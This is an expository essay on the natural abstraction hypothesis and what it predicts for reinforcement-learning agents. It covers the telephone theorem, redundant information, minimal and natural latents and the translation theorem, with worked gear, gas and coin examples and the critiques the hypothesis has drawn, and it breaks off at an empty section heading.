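# The natural abstraction hypothesis and what it predicts for reinforcement-learning agents

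## What the hypothesis claims and what reinforcement learning is

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that a small number of high-level variables capture most of what is worth knowing about any part of the physical world, and that many different minds, human or artificial, come to use roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), has developed the idea since about 2020. His interest in it is practical. People care about trees, windows and other people, and hardly at all about quantum fields, so an AI system that shared their concept of "tree" would be much easier to instruct and inspect than one that divided the world into categories nobody recognises.

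Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts, receives a number that scores how things went, and adjusts itself to receive higher numbers in future. Most of the mathematics behind the hypothesis concerns minds that predict what they observe. An agent that learns from reward does not have to predict its observations, and it can ignore anything that does not affect its score. How much this difference matters depends on the version of the hypothesis.

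### The gear

Wentworth's standard example, from *Anatomy of a Gear*, is a metal gear turning in a gearbox. The atoms in any small patch of the metal vibrate in all directions. Each atom's velocity takes three numbers to describe, so a million atoms take three million. Neighbouring atoms jostle one another, so their vibrations are correlated, but the correlation dies out over a short distance. Someone who knew every velocity in one patch would know almost nothing about how individual atoms vibrate on the far side of the gear.

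The one exception is the gear's rotation speed, which predicts the average motion in every other patch and in the gears that mesh with this one. Averaging the velocities over the patch gives a decent estimate of it, because the jostling mostly cancels. For predicting things elsewhere, this one number can replace all three million. It is an abstraction, meaning a low-dimensional summary (one made of few numbers) that keeps the information relevant elsewhere and drops the rest. It counts as a natural abstraction if many different learning systems come to use it.

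The information the summary must contain depends on the questions one wants to answer. Rotation speed does not help predict the note the gear makes when struck, because the note depends on small vibrations. Wentworth claims only that a few numbers are enough to answer a broad range of questions. He left temperature as a puzzle for his readers, and one replied that it too is a single number that summarizes many energy exchanges between particles and is enough to predict whether something will melt. So the gear has at least two summaries worth tracking, its speed and its temperature, while the jitter of a particular atom is not worth tracking. Which of the two summaries a mind tracks will presumably depend on what that mind is doing.

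### Versions of the claim

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims: many kinds of "agents under selection pressure" converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the abstractions humans use, and they consist mostly of information that stays relevant far from its source. Selection pressure here includes both natural selection and neural network training, so it seems to include reinforcement learning. But when Filan asked what class of agents he had in mind, Wentworth replied that his mathematics did not yet cover the question.

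In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner went through Wentworth's writing and pulled the universality claim, the part about many minds sharing one set of abstractions, apart into four:

- Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same, fairly small set of abstractions (the subset claim). One system may track a gear's speed, another its mass, another its temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of a given atom.
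- The set is roughly discrete. If ω is the gear's speed and T its temperature, one could imagine a mind that tracked only the blend ω^α·T^β, for arbitrary exponents α and β. Sliding the exponents would give an endless family of slightly different concepts. The discreteness claim is that real minds settle on ω and T, or something very close to them, and leave the blends alone.
- General-purpose systems can learn all of the set, given the occasion. A person who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but acquires one after a few examples.
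- Humans and trained networks are both among the systems that draw on the set.

Wentworth also holds that the abstractions are functions of redundant information, meaning roughly information that one can recover from many separate parts of a system, such as the gear's speed, which one can recover from any patch of its metal. Universality and redundancy can each hold without the other. Two networks might share concepts merely because they trained on the same photographs, and the world might be full of redundant information that most minds never learn. Redundancy is also not enough to single out the natural concepts, since the blend ω^α·T^β is just as recoverable from every patch as ω and T are.

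For reward-trained agents, the subset claim is a weak prediction. An agent that learns only one abstraction from the set satisfies it, and strictly speaking so does an agent that learns none, because the empty set is a subset of every set. An agent that tracked things outside the set would count against the claim. Wentworth has elsewhere stated convergence more strongly, as a wide variety of cognitive architectures learning and using approximately the same summaries. An agent that masters its task while knowing almost nothing else about its world is a counterexample to that version. The learnability claim is somewhere between the two in strength. It concerns what an agent could learn if its task changed, not what it has already learned.

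Wentworth accepts that goals affect which concepts a mind ends up with. He gives the example of an alien that observes Earth but does not care about anything on its surface. It would probably have no concept of trees, much like an alien that had never seen the planet. He holds that values affect which of the available concepts a mind uses, but not which concepts are available. Reward complicates this position somewhat. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for keeping a wear index, speed multiplied by temperature, below a limit. The reward depends only on the product, not on speed or temperature separately. The agent may well represent both on the way to computing the product, particularly if separate sensors measure them, but the reward does not require it to.

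Wentworth also argues for a connection between goals and prediction. He told Filan that most agents worth worrying about try to affect things at a distance. If only a little information travels far, an agent can influence distant things only through that information, so an agent with distant goals has to care about it. This seems right as a limit on what information could be useful to an agent, but it leaves open how much of that information any particular goal requires.

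### Measuring information

Claims about what a summary keeps need a unit, and information theory supplies the bit. Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

If a gear is equally likely to turn clockwise or anticlockwise, its direction has one bit of entropy. If it turns clockwise nine times in ten, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, because guessing "clockwise" is usually right.

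Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average once one knows Y. Suppose the gear's speed X has four equally likely values, so its entropy is two bits, and a sensor Y reports only whether the speed is among the two faster or the two slower values. After the reading, two equally likely speeds remain, so H(X|Y) is one bit.

Mutual information is the difference between the two, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

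I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

When two gears mesh, the direction of one determines the direction of the other. If X and Y are the directions of the two gears, and each direction is equally likely, then H(X) is one bit, H(X|Y) is zero, and the mutual information is one bit. The thermal jitter of an atom in the first gear and that of an atom in the second have almost no mutual information.

Wentworth uses this kind of counting to argue for the hypothesis in the AXRP interview. An image that takes a million bits to store can be any one of 2^1,000,000 images. A rule for telling apples from everything else assigns a yes or a no to each image, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. A labelled example provides at most one bit of information about which rule is correct, so a learner with no prior bias would need something like 2^1,000,000 examples. Babies need only one or two, so something must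 rule out most of the possibilities in advance. Wentworth suggests that the world contains a limited number of natural abstractions and that babies attach words to those. The counting establishes that babies have a strong prior, but not that the prior comes from the world. Babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them, so a bias peculiar to human brains would explain the speed just as well.

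Mutual information takes no account of how information is encoded, which matters a good deal for trained networks. If a message is put through a fixed, reversible scrambling function that is easy to run forwards but infeasible to run backwards, the output shares every bit of information with the original but is unreadable. Wentworth points out that an agent could similarly encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out, with what looks like noise in between, and still behave optimally. So optimal behaviour alone does not force recognisable abstractions into an agent's internals. He expects the extra structure to come from solutions that keep working when the network's parameters shift a little, and from strategies that keep working when the data change a little. If he is right, what a reward-trained agent represents depends on how training finds a solution as well as on how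 much reward the solution earns.

### Reinforcement learning

*The Value of Abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on abstraction in reinforcement learning. Its example is a hiker who has pitched camp just east of a river, is west of the river at sunset, and wants to get back to camp.

The state is the full configuration of the environment at a given moment, including the hiker's position and the location of the bridge. An observation is the part of the state that the agent receives, such as the view from the path. An action is what the agent does next, and a policy is its rule for choosing actions from states or observations. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step. A common assumption in the field, the reward hypothesis, is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward over time. DeepMind (2021) began a systematic study of this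 assumption with a thought experiment. A designer, Alice, picks a task and turns it into a signal for a learner, Bob, who acts on the world and receives states in return. The signal is Bob's only guide to what Alice wants, even if he sees the world in great detail.

The return is the sum of the rewards an agent collects from some moment t onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ·r_{t+2} + γ²·r_{t+3} + …

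where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value function gives the expected return from each state s under a given policy π, V^π(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s]. Suppose that reaching camp pays 1, nothing else pays anything, γ is 0.9, and the hiker's policy is to walk straight there. A spot one step from camp has value 1, a spot two steps away 0.9, and a spot three steps away 0.81. Every spot three steps away has that same value, whatever trees happen to grow there.

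Planning means using a model of the environment to work out where possible actions would lead before taking any of them. The computation required can grow quickly with the number of steps, since four possible actions at each step give over a million different sequences of ten. A model-based agent has a model of how the environment responds, either learned or supplied by its designers, and uses it to choose or improve its actions. A model-free agent learns a policy or a value function without being trained to predict the environment's next state. It may still end up with a world model, meaning information inside it that suffices to predict how its environment responds to actions, because "model-free" describes only how it was trained.

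Reinforcement learning has its own notion of abstraction, which only partly overlaps with Wentworth's. A state abstraction is a rule that treats several states as one, as "west of the river" does for many exact positions. Ho and colleagues describe methods that would find this abstraction from the layout of the terrain alone. Places west of the river connect easily with one another and poorly with places to the east, so an algorithm can find the division by recording which states tend to lead to which others. Such abstractions encode how the environment works but not the reward, so they remain useful if the camp moves. Other methods build abstractions around the decision the agent has to make. One speeds up planning by merging all states that share the same best action, which would group two quite different clearings because the hiker should walk east from both. Another trains the abstract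 states to predict future reward. The terrain-based division looks much like a natural abstraction because a surveyor or a fisherman would also find it useful, whereas "places from which to walk east" is useful to few people other than a hiker with this camp.

### Three kinds of agent

The hypothesis has different consequences for different training regimes, three of which matter here. The differences show up in a controller that earns reward for holding Wentworth's gear at 100 revolutions per minute and has sensors for the gear's speed and temperature.

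If the controller trains on reward alone, every adjustment to its parameters traces back to the reward. It has a strong incentive to track speed, but an incentive to track temperature only if heat affects how the gear responds. Otherwise it can discard the thermometer reading without losing reward. Ordinary model-free agents are trained this way, and so are agents that plan with a learned model trained only to predict reward and quantities derived from it.

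The designer can instead add an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective alongside the reward, such as predicting the next set of sensor readings. A controller that ignores temperature is then penalized for the resulting prediction errors, even if temperature is irrelevant to the task. How strongly this shapes what the controller learns depends on the weight of the auxiliary loss and on what the controller has to predict.

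In the remaining case, the controller first trains only to predict a large body of data, such as recordings from thousands of machines, and trains on reward afterwards. Large language models that go on to reinforcement learning follow this order, with text in place of recordings. Such a controller has probably learned about both speed and temperature before it receives its first reward, so the question is whether training on reward preserves that knowledge, reshapes it or lets it decay.

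## Information that survives at a distance or is held in many places

The gear's rotation speed matters far from the patch where it is measured, and it can be recovered from many separate patches. Wentworth based a formal definition of abstraction on each property, starting with distance in 2021.

### The telephone theorem

Wentworth treats physical influence like the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. The wording rarely survives, but the rough length of the message often does. Heat from a toaster reaches a thermometer across the room only through the air in between, so each layer of air passes information to the next.

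Let M₀ be the thing one wants to know about and M₁, M₂, … the successive layers. These form a Markov chain: each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. This holds only if each layer includes every channel between its two sides, which makes it a Markov blanket. In a game of telephone, the whispers alone are not a blanket if a player can ask for the message again, because the previous speaker's memory is also a channel.

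According to the theorem, the mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ approaches a limit as n grows, and any information Mₙ still carries about M₀ in that limit is contained in a quantity that stays the same from layer to layer.

1. Layer n+1 gets its information about M₀ only from layer n, so I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀;Mₙ). Mutual information is never negative, and a sequence that never rises and has a floor must converge.
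2. For anyone who knows Mₙ, a later layer Mₙ₊ₖ adds nothing about M₀. The loss between the two layers therefore equals what Mₙ would add for someone who had seen only Mₙ₊ₖ: I(M₀;Mₙ) − I(M₀;Mₙ₊ₖ) = I(M₀;Mₙ | Mₙ₊ₖ). Because the sequence converges, this quantity shrinks to zero.
3. Far along the chain, then, an observer of Mₙ and an observer of Mₙ₊ₖ hold almost the same beliefs about M₀. Write fₙ(Mₙ) for those beliefs, that is, for the probability distribution P(M₀|Mₙ). Then fₙ(Mₙ) ≈ fₙ₊ₖ(Mₙ₊ₖ), and f is the conserved summary.

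Suppose the message is two fair coin flips, and every player copies the first flip perfectly but gets the second wrong 10% of the time. The message starts with two bits of information. About 1.53 bits remain after one whisper and 1.008 after ten. The amount approaches one bit as the whispers continue, and f depends only on the first flip.

The layers can also be moments in time. In a sealed box of gas, for example, each layer is a snapshot of all the molecules. Collisions soon scramble the individual positions and velocities, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay fixed. Thermodynamics describes the gas with these variables or equivalent ones, which is some evidence that the definition picks out the right things.

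The summary need not be exact at every step. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match an original, discarding the original, cutting two more to match each copy, and so on, with an independent error of typical size σ at every cut. After n rounds, a single string is off by about σ√n, which grows without limit. But there are now 2ⁿ strings, and the typical error in their average never exceeds σ. Information about the original length survives only because so many strings carry some of it. The average changes less with each round, so it becomes the conserved quantity.

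One reader called the mathematics nearly tautological, since it comes down to the fact that one cannot keep losing information forever. That seems fair to the proof, and it points to a real gap, because the theorem doesn't limit how much information survives. Starlight, for example, crosses light years of nearly empty space almost unchanged and can carry a detailed picture. Wentworth for a while assumed that few quantities would survive, because that is usually the case in physics, but he later conceded that this may not be true in general. Another reader pointed out that every pixel he sees counts as information from a distance, while his model of the world contains much less information than all those pixels.

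The summary also depends on the direction of the layers. On AXRP, Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that layers drawn in different directions would give different abstractions of the same house.

### Redundancy by resampling

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth looked for a single summary that would serve every direction. He starts from a set of variables X₁, …, Xₙ with a known joint distribution. Pick one variable at random, throw away its value, and draw a new value from its distribution given all the others. Repeat this for a long time. If X⁰ stands for the starting values and X^∞ for the values at the end, the amount of redundant information is

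I(X⁰; X^∞).

Statisticians use essentially this procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the samples to quickly stop depending on the starting point, but Wentworth is interested in whatever information about the starting point remains.

Take three patches of a gear. All three reveal whether the gear turns clockwise or anticlockwise. Patches 1 and 2 are neighbours and share a local temperature, hot or cold. Each patch also has a jitter of its own, up or down. Every one of these facts is an independent fair coin flip, so the starting state contains five bits: one for direction, one for temperature and three for jitter. A run might go like this:

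| Step | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | clockwise, hot, up | clockwise, hot, down | clockwise, up |
| Redraw patch 1 | clockwise, hot, down | clockwise, hot, down | clockwise, up |
| Redraw patch 2 | clockwise, hot, down | clockwise, hot, up | clockwise, up |
| Redraw patch 3 | clockwise, hot, down | clockwise, hot, up | clockwise, down |

When patch 1 loses its values, patch 2 still shows "clockwise" and "hot", so the redraw has to restore both. Nothing else records patch 1's jitter, so a new coin flip sets it. Once every patch has been redrawn, the final state still gives the original direction and temperature, but the three bits of original jitter are lost. The final state therefore keeps two of the original five bits: I(X⁰; X^∞) = 5 − 3 = 2.

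The temperature survives even though only two patches hold it, which is a weak kind of redundancy. Redrawing two patches at a time is a stricter test. The process eventually discards patches 1 and 2 together, and since patch 3 has no record of their temperature, only the direction, which is one bit, survives.

This works because the patches agree perfectly. Suppose instead that each patch shows only the direction, and shows it wrongly 10% of the time. If patches 2 and 3 both read clockwise, the chance that a redraw makes patch 1 read anticlockwise is

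(0.81 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.11.

Once one patch's reading differs from the other two, redrawing either of those two is equally likely to give either direction. After enough steps, the readings carry no information about their starting values, so the redundant information is zero, even though the gear's direction is the sort of fact the definition should capture.

Adding more variables slows the loss of information. Wentworth considers a stick measured n times, each time with an error of about σ. He alternately redraws the length given the measurements and the measurements given the length. Each round shifts the average by about σ/√n, so T rounds shift it by about σ√(T/n). With a million measurements, a hundred rounds move the average by only about σ/100, but a million rounds move it by about σ. Whether the length counts as conserved therefore depends on which goes to infinity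 first, the number of measurements or the number of rounds. Wentworth says he is ignoring such subtleties in the hope that a mathematician will clean them up.

In a comment on the post, Leon Lang doubted that either choice works. With a finite number of variables, no information survives except in cases of perfect agreement, like the table above. With infinitely many from the start, the surviving information may often be infinite too, which leaves little reason to expect a small summary.

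If the limits do behave, resampling should preserve every quantity that the telephone theorem picks out, however the layers are drawn. One can compute such a quantity from any sufficiently distant layer. If the layers don't overlap, redrawing one variable disturbs at most one of them. The others still determine the quantity, so the new value must be consistent with it. In Filan's house, a single summary would then include both the broadcast and the heart rates. Chan, Lang and Jenner give essentially this argument, but they describe it as a sketch that nobody has turned into a proof.

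### Minimal latents

Wentworth reached redundancy by another route later in 2022, this time starting from the mind that does the learning. Someone who sees many trees can explain what they have in common by supposing that some general facts about trees lie behind all of them. Those facts are a latent variable Λ, a variable that nobody observes and that a model uses to explain what people do observe. A good explanation leaves no unexplained correlation between one tree and another, so Wentworth requires the observations to be independent given Λ:

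P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) × … × P(Xₙ|Λ).

Many latents pass this test, including a useless one that lists every detail of every tree. Wentworth therefore asks for a minimal latent, Λ*. It passes the test, and any other latent that passes must contain all the information Λ* has about the observations.

It follows that a minimal latent can hold only redundant information. Given a list of all the observations except one, only the omitted observation is still uncertain, and it has nothing left to be correlated with. The list therefore passes the test, and by minimality it must contain all the information Λ* has about the observations. This is true whichever observation is omitted, so discarding any single observation destroys none of the information in Λ*, and resampling preserves it.

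For the three patches in the table, the minimal latent consists of the direction and the shared temperature. Given both, only independent jitters remain, and omitting either would leave two patches correlated. The noisy patches have no minimal latent. Wentworth shows that one exists only if perfectly redundant information explains all of the correlation, and these patches have correlated readings but no perfectly redundant information.

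### The exponential-family episode

Even an agreed definition of abstractions would be hard to use if computing them for a realistic system took too long. Wentworth wanted to compute them and check whether trained networks learn them, but by 2023 he had not run this test on a large scale. He hoped a classical theorem in statistics would make the computation manageable.

The theorem concerns sufficient statistics, summaries of data that keep everything relevant to estimating some unknown parameter. To estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution, one needs only the mean and variance of the sample, two numbers however large the sample grows. Few distributions allow this. According to the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, a summary of fixed size exists for repeated independent measurements only if the distribution belongs to an exponential family, meaning that one can write it as

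P(x|θ) = h(x) · exp(U(θ)·g(x)) / Z(θ).

Here θ is the unknown parameter, g(x) is a short list of features of the measurement, U(θ) gives their weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying many such terms adds their features, so the sum of g(x) over the sample is all we need to keep to estimate θ. For the normal distribution, g(x) is the pair (x, x²).

The theorem requires some smoothness, because otherwise one could encode any number of measurements in the digits of a single number and call that a one-dimensional summary. *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971) credits Pitman and Koopman with the first work on the relationship between sufficient statistics and exponential families, and notes that they assumed differentiable densities. The range of possible values must also not depend on the parameter. For numbers drawn uniformly between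 0 and θ, the largest is a sufficient statistic, although the distribution is not in an exponential family.

In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth extended the theorem from independent measurements to networks of variables that each interact directly with only a few neighbours. If D numbers can summarize the whole network, nearly all the variables must follow the exponential form. The exceptions are at most D variables and those close to them in the network. For a circuit of simple logic gates, he puts the total below 36D, so a ten-number summary of a million gates would allow fewer than 360 exceptions.

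He concluded that most abstractions should take roughly this form. If so, a program could store a few features and weights instead of an arbitrary probability distribution. Statistical mechanics offers some support for this, since its Boltzmann distribution belongs to an exponential family, as he pointed out on AXRP. Distributions of this kind are as uncertain as possible given fixed values for some averages, such as the average energy.

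But the theorem is about estimating a parameter from data, whereas an abstraction summarizes one part of the world to predict another. To apply the theorem to abstractions, Wentworth treated the starting values of the resampling process as the parameter and the final values as the data, so that the conserved information would be the sufficient statistic. This requires the conserved information to be small, which nobody had proved. It also requires the final values, given the starting ones, to interact only with their neighbours, as the original variables did. Wentworth had published a proof sketch of this second requirement, but in 2023 he told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the proof was wrong and that he saw an 80% chance that the hoped-for exponential form was false.

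The generalized theorem still holds, and Lang wrote out a formal proof of it, with a few regularity conditions still to settle. But the link to abstraction failed. Wentworth had used the same claim about neighbours to argue that distant variables are independent given what resampling conserves, so that conclusion probably needs a different argument.

### Where the variables come from

All of these definitions start from a list of variables, and which information counts as redundant can change with the list. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles that sit either both near −10 or both near +10 on a line, each with a small random offset. Either position reveals which side the pair is on, so that bit is redundant. A physicist could instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, in which case only the centre of mass reveals the side. Resampling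 the centre of mass given the distance puts it near −10 or +10 with equal probability, so the bit is lost, even though the particles themselves haven't changed. More trivially, listing an atom's velocity twice would make it redundant.

Wentworth replied that physics determines the list of variables well enough. Influences travel between neighbouring regions of space and time, so each variable should describe a local region rather than a mixture of five scattered patches. An evolving creature's senses would not normally produce such a mixture either. Physics leaves open how to describe the inside of each region, but he argues that this choice does not affect the result, provided the process may redraw small groups of variables together.

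The critics were not fully persuaded. Physicists do describe large collections of particles by their centre of mass, which is hardly local. A long series of overlapping local changes of description can also combine into one that involves distant variables. Wentworth's reply seems strongest for the raw physical world, where distance has a clear meaning. It helps less with his own example of pencils, whose shared features he treats as redundant across many pencils. As Lang noted in his comment on *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, each variable in that example already describes a pencil, so someone has picked out the pencils before applying the mathematics.

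Lang also asked whose probabilities the resampling uses. If they are a particular observer's, the abstractions may also depend on that observer. When Filan raised a similar question about deterministic worlds on AXRP, Wentworth gave a partial answer. Any observer measures with limited precision, and chaos magnifies the error. On a billiard table, each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty in a ball's angle, so an error of a nanometre soon makes the balls' positions unpredictable. Different observers would therefore lose track of much the same details, even if they started with somewhat different beliefs.

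### Infinite distances and finite gears

Taken literally, the telephone theorem implies that even the gear's speed is lost. The speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it long before it reaches another galaxy, and nobody could recover it at the heat death of the universe. Chan, Lang and Jenner argue that most useful abstractions are like this, relevant over some range and irrelevant beyond it. A theory of them would have to explain whether the world has distinct levels of detail or levels that blend gradually, which a theorem about the infinite limit does not address.

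Wentworth agreed entirely. He said he had kept his proofs informal partly because he expected to replace the limits with finite approximations and did not yet know how best to do so. The critics thought most of the work still lay in developing those approximations, whereas he had suggested in earlier posts that much of the theory was already in place.

In *The Lightcone Theorem* (May 2023), Wentworth wrote that the telephone theorem had been his main foundation for about a year and a half, and he proposed a possible replacement. He and David Lorell later developed a definition that combines the independence requirement with a separate redundancy requirement and applies to as few as two variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses this definition.

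## Natural latents: when one mind's variables can be translated into another's

Two models can make exactly the same predictions while working differently inside, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularised. For example, an AI system might forecast the weather as well as a meteorologist does without having anything inside it that corresponds to "cold front". Wentworth and Lorell ask what must be true of one agent's variables for them to be recoverable from another's, given that the two agents make the same predictions but neither knows which variables the other uses.

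### Mediators and redunds

The two agents, Alice and Bob, are Bayesian, meaning that each assigns probabilities to what it might observe and updates them on evidence. Both observe X₁ and X₂, which could be two distant patches of a gear, and they give every combination of values the same probability:

P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model).

Each also has a latent variable, Λᴬ or Λᴮ, that explains why the patches are correlated. The two latents may look nothing like each other.

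A latent Λ is a mediator if the observables are independent given Λ, a condition Wentworth had already required of minimal latents. If they are only approximately independent, the error is the information they still share once Λ is known, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), measured in bits. Λ is a mediator to within ε_med if this error is at most ε_med.

A redund is a variable that you can work out from either observable alone, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, a bicycle's colour is a redund over small patches of a photograph of it if any one patch is enough to tell the colour. Λ′ is a redund to within ε_red if the uncertainty that remains about it after seeing only one observable is at most ε_red for each observable, so that H(Λ′|X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ′|X₂) ≤ ε_red.

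A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund. Strictly, this defines only deterministic natural latents; stochastic ones may contain some randomness of their own.

With more than two observables, a redund must be recoverable from each one alone, which is stricter than the earlier test of leaving one out. In the gear example, all three patches show the direction of rotation, and patches 1 and 2 also share a temperature. The natural latent between patches 1 and 3 is the direction, and between patches 1 and 2 it is the direction and the temperature together. There is no natural latent across all three, because a mediator must include the temperature and a redund can't include something that patch 3 doesn't show. The same patches did have a minimal latent, so the new conditions are harder to meet.

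### Why a mediator determines every redund

The main theorem is that any mediator Λ determines any redund Λ′ over the same observables. Intuitively, Λ contains all the information the two observables share, and both observables contain Λ′, so Λ must contain it too.

The exact version has a short proof. For any fixed value of Λ, the observables are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ′, so they always agree. If Λ′ could still take two values, with probabilities p and 1 − p, two independent copies of it would disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That probability must be 0, so p is 0 or 1, and Λ′ has only one possible value given Λ.

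For the approximate version, split the remaining uncertainty about Λ′ into what X₁ would resolve and what it would not:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁).

The second term is at most H(Λ′|X₁), and so at most ε_red. To bound the first, add X₂ to what one learns alongside Λ′, which can only increase the information about X₁:

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂) ≤ ε_med + ε_red.

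The last step uses the fact that X₂ on its own leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′, so X₁ can't supply more than that. Adding the two terms gives

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell derive the same bound with diagrams. They attach one copy of Λ′ to each observable, and each copy adds at most ε_red to the error.

The bound weakens as the noise increases. Suppose a gear is equally likely to turn either way, and two patches each report the direction wrongly 1% of the time, independently. The true direction is an exact mediator, and either report leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. Any other exact mediator must therefore leave at most about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the direction. If the patches are wrong 10% of the time, each leaves about 0.47 bits and the bound rises to 0.94. This guarantees almost nothing, because the direction has only one bit of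 entropy.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so the theorem applies to it in both roles. As a redund, it is determined by every other mediator, so it is the smallest mediator. It is also the largest redund, because as a mediator it determines every other redund.

Suppose that temperature is a natural latent between two well-separated chunks of gas in a sealed box. A record of every molecule in the space between the chunks would also be a mediator, and although it would contain far more detail than necessary, one could compute the temperature from it. Whether the gas is hotter than 50°C is a redund because one can tell from either chunk alone, and one can also tell from the temperature.

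If Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents over the same observables, each determines the other, either exactly or to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits.

Agents can represent the same information with different variables. Some differences are harmless, such as using Celsius or Fahrenheit. But suppose two patches of a gear share only their speed ω and temperature T. The pair (ω, T) is then a natural latent, and so is (ωT, ω/T), because anyone who knows the second pair can solve for the first. The product ωT alone is not a natural latent, because the patches remain correlated given its value. The theorem therefore excludes an agent that keeps only a blend such as ωT and uses it as a full explanation, but it doesn't favor speed and temperature over two blends that contain the same information. The discreteness claim, that real minds settle on ω and T themselves, would need a separate argument.

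### The translation theorem

Alice now wants a guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent Bob has. She knows that he agrees with her about the observables and that his latent, like hers, is a mediator. By the translation theorem, she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

The "if" half follows from the previous theorem. Alice's latent is a redund and Bob's is a mediator, so his determines hers. This step relies on their agreement about the observables. Bob could compute Alice's latent, f₁(X₁), from his own observations. Because he assigns the observables the same probabilities as she does, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) match exactly as often in his model as in hers.

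For the "only if" half, suppose that every mediator Bob could choose determines Alice's latent, Λᴬ. Bob could choose X₁ itself, which is a mediator because once X₁ is fixed, it can't be correlated with anything. So X₁ must determine Λᴬ. Bob could also choose X₂, so X₂ must determine Λᴬ too. Λᴬ is therefore a redund, and since it was already a mediator, it is natural. If Alice tolerates ε bits of error in the translation, the same argument shows that her latent is a redund to within ε.

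The assumption that Alice's latent is a mediator is necessary because, without it, her latent could be a constant. A constant is a function of any latent Bob could have, so it translates perfectly but contains no information.

The theorem also guarantees translation in only one direction. Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's doesn't, and the theorem doesn't let her recover it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this guarantee to test whether a current concept should carry over into later theories, as Newtonian gravity had to reappear in general relativity as a limiting case. The test is whether the concept is a natural latent over parts of the world that the current theory already predicts correctly. If it is, any later theory that makes the same predictions and fully explains the correlation between those parts must contain it.

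The theorem doesn't establish that Bob uses Alice's latent as a variable of his own. His list of molecules might contain the temperature only implicitly. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal arguments for actual convergence. A system that predicts some observations from others through a narrow channel should tend to keep the smallest mediator, and a system that must not depend on any single input should tend to track the largest redund. Both seem reasonable as tendencies, but the translation theorem alone doesn't prove the universality claim.

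### A coin and a box of gas

In a numerical example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which just records whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times.

The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The first batch's median is an approximate redund, because the first batch determines it completely and the second almost always has the same median. Disagreement is common only when the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so the doubtful cases have a prior probability of about 0.06. In those cases the median is roughly as uncertain as a fair coin flip, which suggests an average error of about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

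With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate halves this bound, because the error for the first batch is zero. The true figure is roughly 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose here but of the right order of magnitude.

The median itself is not a natural latent, though. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, most of which concerns how biased the coin is, and the median accounts for less than one of them. The exact bias has the opposite problem. It explains all the correlation, but it has endlessly many decimal places and a thousand flips settle only the first one or two. A compromise is to divide the possible fractions of heads into equal ranges and record which range the first batch fell in. The approximate errors, in bits, are:

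| Number of ranges | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (the median) | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 1.2 |

Finer ranges explain more of the correlation but are harder to read off the other batch. None of these summaries makes both errors small.

Wentworth and Lorell's main example is a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container, which they discuss without formulas. An observer who doesn't know the gas's temperature can estimate it very precisely from any chunk with a great many molecules, so temperature is an approximate redund. Chaotic collisions scramble everything else, so chunks that aren't too close together are roughly independent given the temperature. Temperature is therefore also an approximate mediator.

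The coin's trade-off presumably returns in the last decimal places of the temperature. If we round coarsely, two chunks of gas will nearly always give the same value, but they still share the digits that rounding removed. If we keep too many digits, the chunks give different values. Because a gas has so many molecules, this affects only digits that hardly anyone cares about, so temperature is a much better summary of a gas than the median is of a coin. But those digits still count in a theorem stated in bits.

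The same conditions give a finite version of the telephone theorem, which doesn't require taking a limit. If a system almost certainly conserves one part of its state over T steps and thoroughly scrambles the rest, the conserved part should be an approximate natural latent between the first state and the state T steps later.

### When no natural latent exists

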